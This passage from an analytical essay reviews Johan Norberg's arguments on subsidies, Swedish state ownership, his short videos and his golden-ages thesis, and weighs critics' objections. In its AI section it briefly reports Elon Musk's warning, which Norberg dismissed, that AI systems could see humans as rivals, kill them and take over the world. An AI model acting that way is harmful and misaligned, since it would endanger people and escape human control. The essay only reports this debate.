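He supported this complaint with examples in the conversation with Pethokoukis. France and Germany spent heavily on Quaero, a European rival to Google that hardly anyone now remembers. Some 49 American states tried to create a biotechnology cluster. Norberg says that if one had succeeded, people would have credited the subsidy, although one success in so many attempts might be luck. He accepts that private investors also fail all the time, but argues that they risk their own money and stop when a project is failing, whereas governments tend to spend more on it.

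At the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Norberg also cited the American shortage of infant formula. Tariffs and regulations had kept production in the United States, so problems at one factory left the whole country short.

A critic would point to government projects that worked. The American military and space programmes bought most of the early microchips, and a Pentagon agency paid for the network that became the internet. Norberg credits Silicon Valley's success to entrepreneurs whom nobody directed, but their industry developed partly with public money. His point about luck also applies here, since people remember the internet and forget the failures. He shows that a few successes cannot justify subsidies in general, but by the same reasoning Quaero is not enough to discredit them all.

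Norberg contributed to a Cato project on 13 October 2026. The project's introductory essay, *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack* (Lincicome, 2026), describes a "state corporatism" that goes beyond subsidies and ties the American government to private firms in steel, semiconductors, defence and mining.

According to its summary, Norberg's commentary *What America Should Learn From Sweden’s State Ownership Failure* (2026) argues that public ownership replaces the feedback of a decentralised market with organised lobbying and institutional self-preservation. Swedish state ownership led to mounting losses and eventually to privatisation, according to the summary of a companion essay, *Vodka, Burgers, and a Black Hole* (2026).

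In 2018 Norberg said that Sweden was not socialist because the state did not own the means of production, and eight years later he warned Americans about Swedish state ownership. The two positions are compatible, since a state can own some companies in a mostly private economy. Swedish industry had little public ownership by West European standards. While the Social Democrats ruled from 1932 to 1976, state enterprise grew only about as fast as the economy.

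Sweden's most radical plan for collective ownership also achieved little. According to an IEA review of another of Norberg's works on Sweden, the economist Rudolf Meidner designed funds that would have controlled an ever-growing share of the country's capital. The funds Sweden introduced in the 1980s had upper limits and only bought existing shares.

The smaller the state's holdings were, the less of Sweden's decline they can explain. The film blames that decline mainly on taxes and spending. The holdings may still show how politicians run companies, which is the more useful lesson for a government that has started buying stakes. Norway is the obvious counterexample. Since 2001 the state has controlled five of Oslo's biggest listed companies, which account for about half the value of the stock market, and the country is still very rich, although its oil meant it could afford a good deal of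 waste.

### "New and Improved" and "Dead Wrong"

Norberg also makes videos a few minutes long. His web series *New and Improved* began on 17 November 2021 and tells the stories of things such as shipping containers, fertiliser and the umbrella (Hawkins, 2021, *Johan Norberg’s New & Improved Web Series Debuts November 17*). An episode on the microchip followed in May 2023 (Free To Choose Network, *Johan Norberg's New and Improved*).

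Coffee is another subject, and Norberg used it at the Competitive Enterprise Institute to explain how markets work. Tens of thousands of people contribute to one cup, including chemists who make pheromones to keep moths from breeding among the stored beans. Most of them will never meet the drinker, and they are guided by prices rather than a "coffee czar". The example presents Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge in terms that suit a short film.

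*Dead Wrong* is more combative. Each episode states a common belief, declares it "dead wrong" and rebuts it. The Free To Choose Network advertises episodes disputing claims that Chinese imports destroy American jobs, that big technology companies need regulating to protect free speech, and that the welfare state made Scandinavians trust one another. On the last, Norberg suggests that trust may have come first and made the welfare state possible.

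This form makes an argument easy to follow but encourages overstatement. One episode rejects three claims at once: that racism is a Western invention, that colonialism is the defining experience of human history, and that the West enslaved more people than anyone else. A viewer could reasonably accept one and reject the others. Another episode, on outsourcing public services, gives the verdict "dead wrong" even though its description calls outsourcing "certainly not ideal".

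### Artificial intelligence

On 14 November 2018 Norberg used the same format in a *Dead Wrong* episode about Elon Musk, who had been warning that artificial intelligence was "more dangerous than nukes". The episode's description says that Musk expects super-robots to see humans as rivals, kill them in self-defence and take over the world, and it calls him dead wrong (Norberg, 2018). The Free To Choose Network's version adds that science fiction fans will have to keep on imagining. Neither description gives reasons for calling him wrong.

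The description makes Musk's warning sound narrower than it was. He was also calling for public oversight of AI, which a person can think sensible even if they find the story of murderous robots silly.

In 2018 AI programs could beat the best Go players but struggled to write a coherent page. By 2026 they were writing software and proving theorems. Musk asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems when he signed an open letter in March 2023, and he launched his own AI company a few months later.

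Norberg has made few known remarks on AI since then. The clearest come from his conversation with Pethokoukis, recorded when *The Capitalist Manifesto* was new. He said America was ahead of China because Chinese developers have to teach their machines what not to say as well as what to say, and because America attracts talent from abroad. He said more than half of America's top AI experts had a background or education in another country, and almost a third came from China.

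Later in the conversation he named AI, mRNA technology and the new space race as frontiers of the economy. He complained of "a mindset and a regulatory situation" in which people don't want to experiment with new and strange things. This suggests he worries about rules that hold back new technology, including AI, but he did not say which AI rules he would oppose.

He developed the general point at the Competitive Enterprise Institute in October 2023, without mentioning AI. He said that regulations get in the way of people who need to adapt, and that they hinder innovators most because officials could not have had a new product in mind when they wrote the rules. In the book he accepts that some regulations are necessary, such as those for safety. He has not said whether AI needs such regulations, what it will do to jobs, or whether he would still call Musk's warning dead wrong.

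## "Progress", "Open" and "Peak Human": openness as the cause of golden ages

Norberg develops one argument across three books. *Progress* (2016) argues that human life has improved, *Open* (2020) explains why, and *Peak Human* (2025) examines why earlier periods of improvement ended.

*Progress* covers ten subjects: food, sanitation, life expectancy, poverty, violence, the environment, literacy, freedom, equality and the prospects of the next generation. David Henderson's review for Econlib, *What a Wonderful World*, cites the book's figures showing that the French and English lived on 1,700 to 2,200 calories a day in the middle of the eighteenth century. Henderson read the footnotes and found published research behind virtually every claim. Business Insider's *10 reasons 2016 is the best time to be alive* (2016) reports that literacy rose from 12 per cent to nearly 90 per cent in two hundred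 years. Norberg meant the good news partly as a warning, arguing in *Why can’t we see that we’re living in a golden age?* (2016) that people who overlook progress start hunting for scapegoats. He also thought it an understatement to say that freedom was still advancing. That judgement has aged badly, and his allies at HumanProgress, a Cato project, now concede that political and economic freedoms have come under sustained attack.

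*Open* attributes the improvement to openness, which for Norberg means a society's readiness to admit foreign goods, people and ideas and to tolerate dissent. This openness lets a society draw on the ideas of people beyond its borders. The book also tries to explain why people turn against something that benefits them. Reason's *How Civilizations Lose Their Spark—and How We Might Keep Ours* (2025), an extract from *Peak Human*, restates the explanation that humans are both "traders" and "tribalists", who prospered by exploring and exchanging but survived by reacting quickly to danger. Because our ancestors lived in a more dangerous world, people now take alarm too easily, and in a war, an epidemic or a recession they look for someone to blame and try to shut outsiders out. Since everybody has both instincts, Norberg needed history to explain which one prevails in a given century. A reviewer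 in The Daily Economy regards *Peak Human* as a second, better attempt at the story in *Open*, which was published during a pandemic.

### Seven golden ages

Norberg defines a golden age as a period in which many innovations transform many fields within a short time. The society must stand out in cultural creativity, scientific discovery, technology and economic growth, compared both with other societies of the time and with what came before and after. Military conquest does not qualify a society. His seven cases are Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, the Roman Republic and early Empire, the Abbasid caliphate with its capital at Baghdad, China under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic, and the Anglosphere, the English-speaking countries since the Industrial Revolution.

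In HumanProgress' interview *The Pattern Behind History's Golden Ages*, Norberg says he asked the smartest people he knew, read historians and economic historians, drew up a long list of golden ages, and kept those that seemed too impressive to leave out. He says a longer book could have included many more.

Norberg's definition of a golden age already includes part of his argument. If a golden age has to stand out from what came after it, a society that rose and never declined would not qualify, so every past golden age must have ended. He also associates golden ages with a culture of optimism that encourages experiment, and later treats both as causes.

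All seven civilizations practised slavery and denied women basic rights, and Norberg says he would probably have been a destitute peasant in any of the older ones. He claims only that they gave more people more freedom and a better living than their rivals did.

Several of the admirers of *Peak Human* are Norberg's colleagues at the Cato Institute. Vasquez (2025), a Cato vice president, recommends it as a lesson for Donald Trump in *The Real Threats to Golden Ages Come From Within*. Chelsea Follett, who conducted the HumanProgress interview, and Marian Tupy, who presented the findings of *Progress* after a forum at the institute, also work there. Outside Cato, *The Economist* named *Progress*, *Open* and *Peak Human* among its books of the year, and Smith (2025), in *Have we reached peak humanity?*, a review for the left-leaning *New Statesman*, found *Peak Human* broad-brush but "engaging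 and persuasive".

### How they rise and how they decline

Golden ages begin when people borrow ideas from other cultures. Athens had poor soil, so its people had to trade, and they learned from Egypt, Mesopotamia and the Phoenicians. Roman soldiers fought with Spanish swords, and Roman shipwrights copied Carthaginian ships. The Abbasids paid scholars to translate books from other cultures.

A society can progress only so far by imitating others. Its people must also be free to combine what they borrow with their own ideas, even when this annoys the elite or the majority. Norberg thinks this requires the rule of law, secure property, crowded cities and, above all, no single authority able to forbid whatever it dislikes. When more people try things, they come up with more bad ideas but also a few very good ones. Success then makes people more optimistic and so more willing to experiment.

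The condition about authority is the loosest part. Emperors or caliphs ruled in three of the seven cases, and Norberg (2025) admits in *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail* that they held power over life and death. He says that laws and individual rights still constrained them, though it was best to remind the emperor of this when he was in a good mood. A limit that depends on the ruler's mood hardly divides power. If a tolerant autocrat satisfies the condition as well as an assembly does, it requires little more than a government that leaves people alone.

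Norberg, following the economic historian Joel Mokyr, argues that decline begins with elites who owe their position to the old ways and want to stop further change. Mokyr named this tendency Cardwell's Law, after a historian who observed that most societies stay inventive only briefly. Such elites are always present, but Norberg thinks they win when people are afraid. After a plague, an invasion or a famine, people want stability and accept a strong ruler who promises it. The ruler enforces one doctrine, punishes dissenters, takes control of the economy and shuts out foreigners, which leaves the society less able to cope with the original threat. Norberg calls the turning point a "death-to-Socrates moment", after the philosopher whom the Athenians executed in 399 BC, following their defeat by Sparta.

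### Song China and the Ming

The first emperor of Song China put civilians above generals and, unusually, did not kill officials who disagreed with him. Candidates for office sat examinations, which two examiners marked without knowing the candidates' names. Peasants could own land and move about. *Johan Norberg’s History of the World in 7 Golden Ages* (2025), a review in Advisor Perspectives, quotes Norberg's figure that 60 to 70 per cent of farmers owned their land. Harvests more than doubled and fed much larger cities. Kaifeng, the capital, grew to 1.3 million people when London had fewer than 20,000. Artisans smelted iron with coal, and printers used movable type.

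Much of this freedom began with ordinary people. City rules confined them to walled districts by occupation and kept them indoors after dark, until drums signalled that they could go to market. Traders and worshippers broke the rules, and the authorities gave way when they saw that the results were good. Norberg sees the same pattern in Deng Xiaoping's reforms of the late 1970s, which extended experiments that Chinese farmers had already begun.

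Invaders from the north took Kaifeng in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest of the Song in 1279. Norberg thinks China could still have recovered, because the technology, many of the trade routes and a great fleet had survived. The Ming dynasty took over in 1368 and promised stability after the chaos. By his account, the Ming tied people to their villages and professions, made foreign trade punishable by death, let the fleet rot in harbour, burned the maps and made people dress as their ancestors had centuries earlier. This brought stability, but also hundreds of years of stagnation.

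Econlib (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s review of the book, which says that Chinese incomes fell by half between 1080 and 1400, largely because of Ming policies. But the Ming ruled for only the last 32 of those 320 years. A reader objected on the site that war and plague under the Mongols were likelier causes, which must be right unless nearly all of the fall came at the end.

The Ming also turned inward more slowly and less completely than Norberg's summary suggests. The admiral Zheng He's fleet made China's most famous ocean voyages on Ming orders between 1405 and 1433, while the dynasty banned private voyages. A later Ming emperor relaxed that ban in 1567.

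Norberg is more convincing when he argues that they stopped China from recovering. The Conservative's *Peak Human* (2026) highlights his most telling comparison. When a Ming emperor ended the voyages in 1433, nobody in China could overrule him. Columbus failed to persuade the kings of Portugal, France and England, and then found a sponsor in Spain. This is good evidence for the value of divided power, regardless of how the Ming affected incomes.

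How much China lost under the Ming depends on whether Song growth was leading to an industrial revolution. Norberg says that Song China came closer to one than any other classic civilisation. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, also credits Song China with starting an economic revolution long before England, but distinguishes a premodern kind, with slow growth and no basis in science, from the modern kind. If China had only the premodern kind, the Ming may have ended a period of prosperity but not prevented an industrial revolution.

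### The Dutch Republic in 1672

The Dutch tolerated several faiths while their neighbours fought religious wars, and they published books that other countries burned. They started with little land and no great army but became the richest people in Europe.

In 1672 France and England attacked the Dutch Republic at the same time. Norberg describes a panic in which the public handed power to William of Orange as stadtholder, the highest executive official. Rioters lynched Johan de Witt, who had led the republic through its best years, and ate parts of his body. Strict Calvinists then purged the universities of Enlightenment thinkers. The episode contains every element of Norberg's theory of decline, from the outside threat to the scapegoat.

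Later events fit this account less well. Norberg names John Locke among the thinkers who moved to the republic to work in peace, but Locke arrived in 1683, eleven years after the lynching. Pierre Bayle, another founder of the Enlightenment, settled in Rotterdam in 1681. Dutch tolerance evidently survived the purge well enough to attract them. Norberg also credits William's invasion of England in 1688 with bringing Dutch ideas about limited monarchy, free trade and free speech to Britain, so in his account the strong ruler who ended the Dutch golden age helped to start Britain's. The Conservative doubts that William had this effect and traces government by consent to older Germanic law. That would make William less important, but the Dutch decline would still have come later than 1672.

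The small country also had to pay for repeated wars against much larger ones, and it declared bankruptcy in 1715. It might have lost its lead even if nobody had interfered with the universities.

### Seabright's objection

Paul Seabright, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, enjoyed the book but thought its argument suspiciously neat. In *Messy versus Tidy*, Seabright (2026) compares it to a study that explains a champion football team's success by saying the team found a great way to score goals. He accepts that the seven societies were open and innovative but wants to know how they became so, because, he argues, nobody can simply decide to be open and no ruler can make a people open.

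Norberg partly agrees, writing that open institutions often came out of revolutions, accidents or fierce competition with rivals. CEI's *Best books of 2025* lists as one of his main observations that nobody can impose a golden age from above. Yet he also tells readers that it is up to them whether the open or the closed mentality prevails. Both can be true if closing a society is easier than opening one. A Ming emperor could ban foreign trade by decree, but the Song emperors could only stop punishing people who were already breaking the rules. Norberg's history is therefore more useful as advice for a society that is already open than for one that wants to be.

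Seabright's other complaint is harder to answer. He asks whether luck or something systematic explains why some golden ages lasted much longer than others. Athens's lasted 75 years by his count, from the victory over Persia at Salamis in 480 BC to the city's defeat by Sparta. The Dutch golden age also lasted less than a century, while those of Rome, Song China and the United States each lasted more than two.

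Norberg's book has no good explanation for why some golden ages lasted longer than others. Divided power cannot be the answer, because the Dutch had much more of it than the Song. Safety from invasion is a better explanation. Norberg says that Britain could devote more resources to development because it was safer from foreign invaders than the Dutch Republic, but that safety depended on geography, which he says is not the secret of golden ages. It also fails to explain the Song, who lost their capital in 1127 and still carried on for another century and a half. The dates are also uncertain. CEI dates Rome's golden age from 27 BC, when Augustus became sole ruler, which is an odd starting point given Norberg's distrust of strong men. Norberg includes the Republic as well, which makes Rome's golden age even longer and increases the contrast with Athens.

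### Choosing only successes

Norberg chose his seven cases because they succeeded, so the fact that all of them were open is weaker evidence that openness causes golden ages than it seems. Many societies that failed may have been open too. The Phoenicians traded all over the Mediterranean before the Athenians did, and Corinth was a great port, but neither is among his cases.

Norberg uses this reasoning himself against the objection that slavery paid for the golden ages. According to Smith, he replies that other societies had slaves and did not flourish. That is a fair reply, but testing openness the same way would mean looking for open societies that did not flourish, and the book covers only seven successes.

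Norberg has better evidence when he compares one society at different times, since the place and the people stay much the same. His best case is the Abbasid caliphate. He dates the start of its decline to some 200 years before the Mongol sack of Baghdad in 1258, which many histories treat as the end of its golden age. From about 1065 the state built religious schools, called madrasas, to teach one version of Sunni Islam and counter its rivals. Scholars who had lived on fees, patronage or a side business now took government salaries, on condition that they repeated the approved doctrine. Norberg says that the number of texts on science and technology fell in the areas where these schools opened. If so, the Mongols cannot have caused the fall, and the local pattern suggests that the schools did.

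Even here the trouble started before the schools. In the book's Abbasid chapter, Norberg writes that Baghdad suffered from revolts and a drier climate, and that separatists broke away parts of the empire and left the rulers short of taxes. These troubles may have caused both the repression and the scientific decline. Norberg believes that the society could have survived the shocks and that its reaction to them did the lasting damage. One could test this against an open society that stayed open through a comparable shock, and his book includes one. The Dutch fought Spain for most of the eighty years to 1648, kept their tolerance and their trade, and ended the war richer. Norberg could make more of this example.

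The Song case suggests the opposite. The Song state was still rich and had not closed its society when the Mongols destroyed it. Norberg likes to say that outsiders can kill people but not curiosity, but in China the Mongols at least cleared the way for the people who did kill curiosity.

Modern statistics can include countries that failed, which avoids the problem of studying only successful ones. *Violence, Living Standards, and Inequality in Modern Times* uses data from many countries and finds that improvements in property rights, the rule of law and free trade consistently come before sustained growth in income per person. This supports Norberg's economics, although these improvements may precede growth without causing it, and modern growth rates are not evidence about what caused Greek drama or Dutch painting.

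### Half of all progress since 1990

Norberg considers the present the greatest golden age of all. His reason, according to RNZ's *Decline and fall*, an article based on an interview with him, is that half of all improvements in living standards over the past 10,000 years have come since 1990.

The book measures this by GDP per capita, the value of what the economy produces divided by the number of people, in a passage that Advisor Perspectives quotes. The article gives no measure. Norberg made a similar claim in his 2016 article, comparing 25 years with the preceding 25,000, but worded it more carefully as "almost as much".

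Going back 10,000 years makes Norberg's claim sound more dramatic but adds hardly any growth. DeLong (2017), in *Rethinking Productivity Growth*, puts average income at less than $1.50 a day, close to subsistence, from 7000 BC to AD 1500. The claim therefore amounts to saying that average income has roughly doubled since 1990.

The claim is roughly right for income on the most favourable measure. Reason's *There's Never Been A Better Time to Be Alive* reports that world GDP per person rose from $6,600 to $10,000 in the thirty years to about 2016, so only a third of the final level was new. Estimates that adjust for local prices give more weight to China and India and bring that share close to half. Total GDP more than doubled over the same period, from $33 trillion to $73 trillion, but much of that increase came from population growth.

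The claim is wrong for living standards in the broader sense that Norberg himself used in *Progress*. World life expectancy rose from about 30 in 1800 to about 64 in 1990 and about 73 today, so only around a fifth of the gain came after 1990. Most of the rise in literacy also came before 1990. Of the broader measures, the fall in extreme poverty best fits his emphasis on recent decades.

### Could civilisation end?

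Norberg worries about closing borders but doubts that civilisation can now collapse completely. When Rome fell, Europeans forgot how to build aqueducts and lost works of philosophy for a thousand years. Today people on every continent have access to the latest science, and he counts roughly fifty prosperous, open societies. If the leading countries failed, others would carry on. He allows one exception, if "we do something really bad", but did not say in the interview what he meant. A large nuclear war is the obvious candidate, since it could ruin many of these societies at once.

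Norberg also expects future golden ages to be more diluted, because countries can now copy one another too quickly for any of them to get far ahead. Smith is less sure that easier exchange will keep helping. He thinks people already feel defeated by the amount of digital information they receive, and that AI adds to the unease by making that information harder to trust.

Spreading knowledge widely does more to prevent its loss than to prevent stagnation. By Norberg's own account, the Ming inherited most of what the Song knew, and China still fell behind for centuries.
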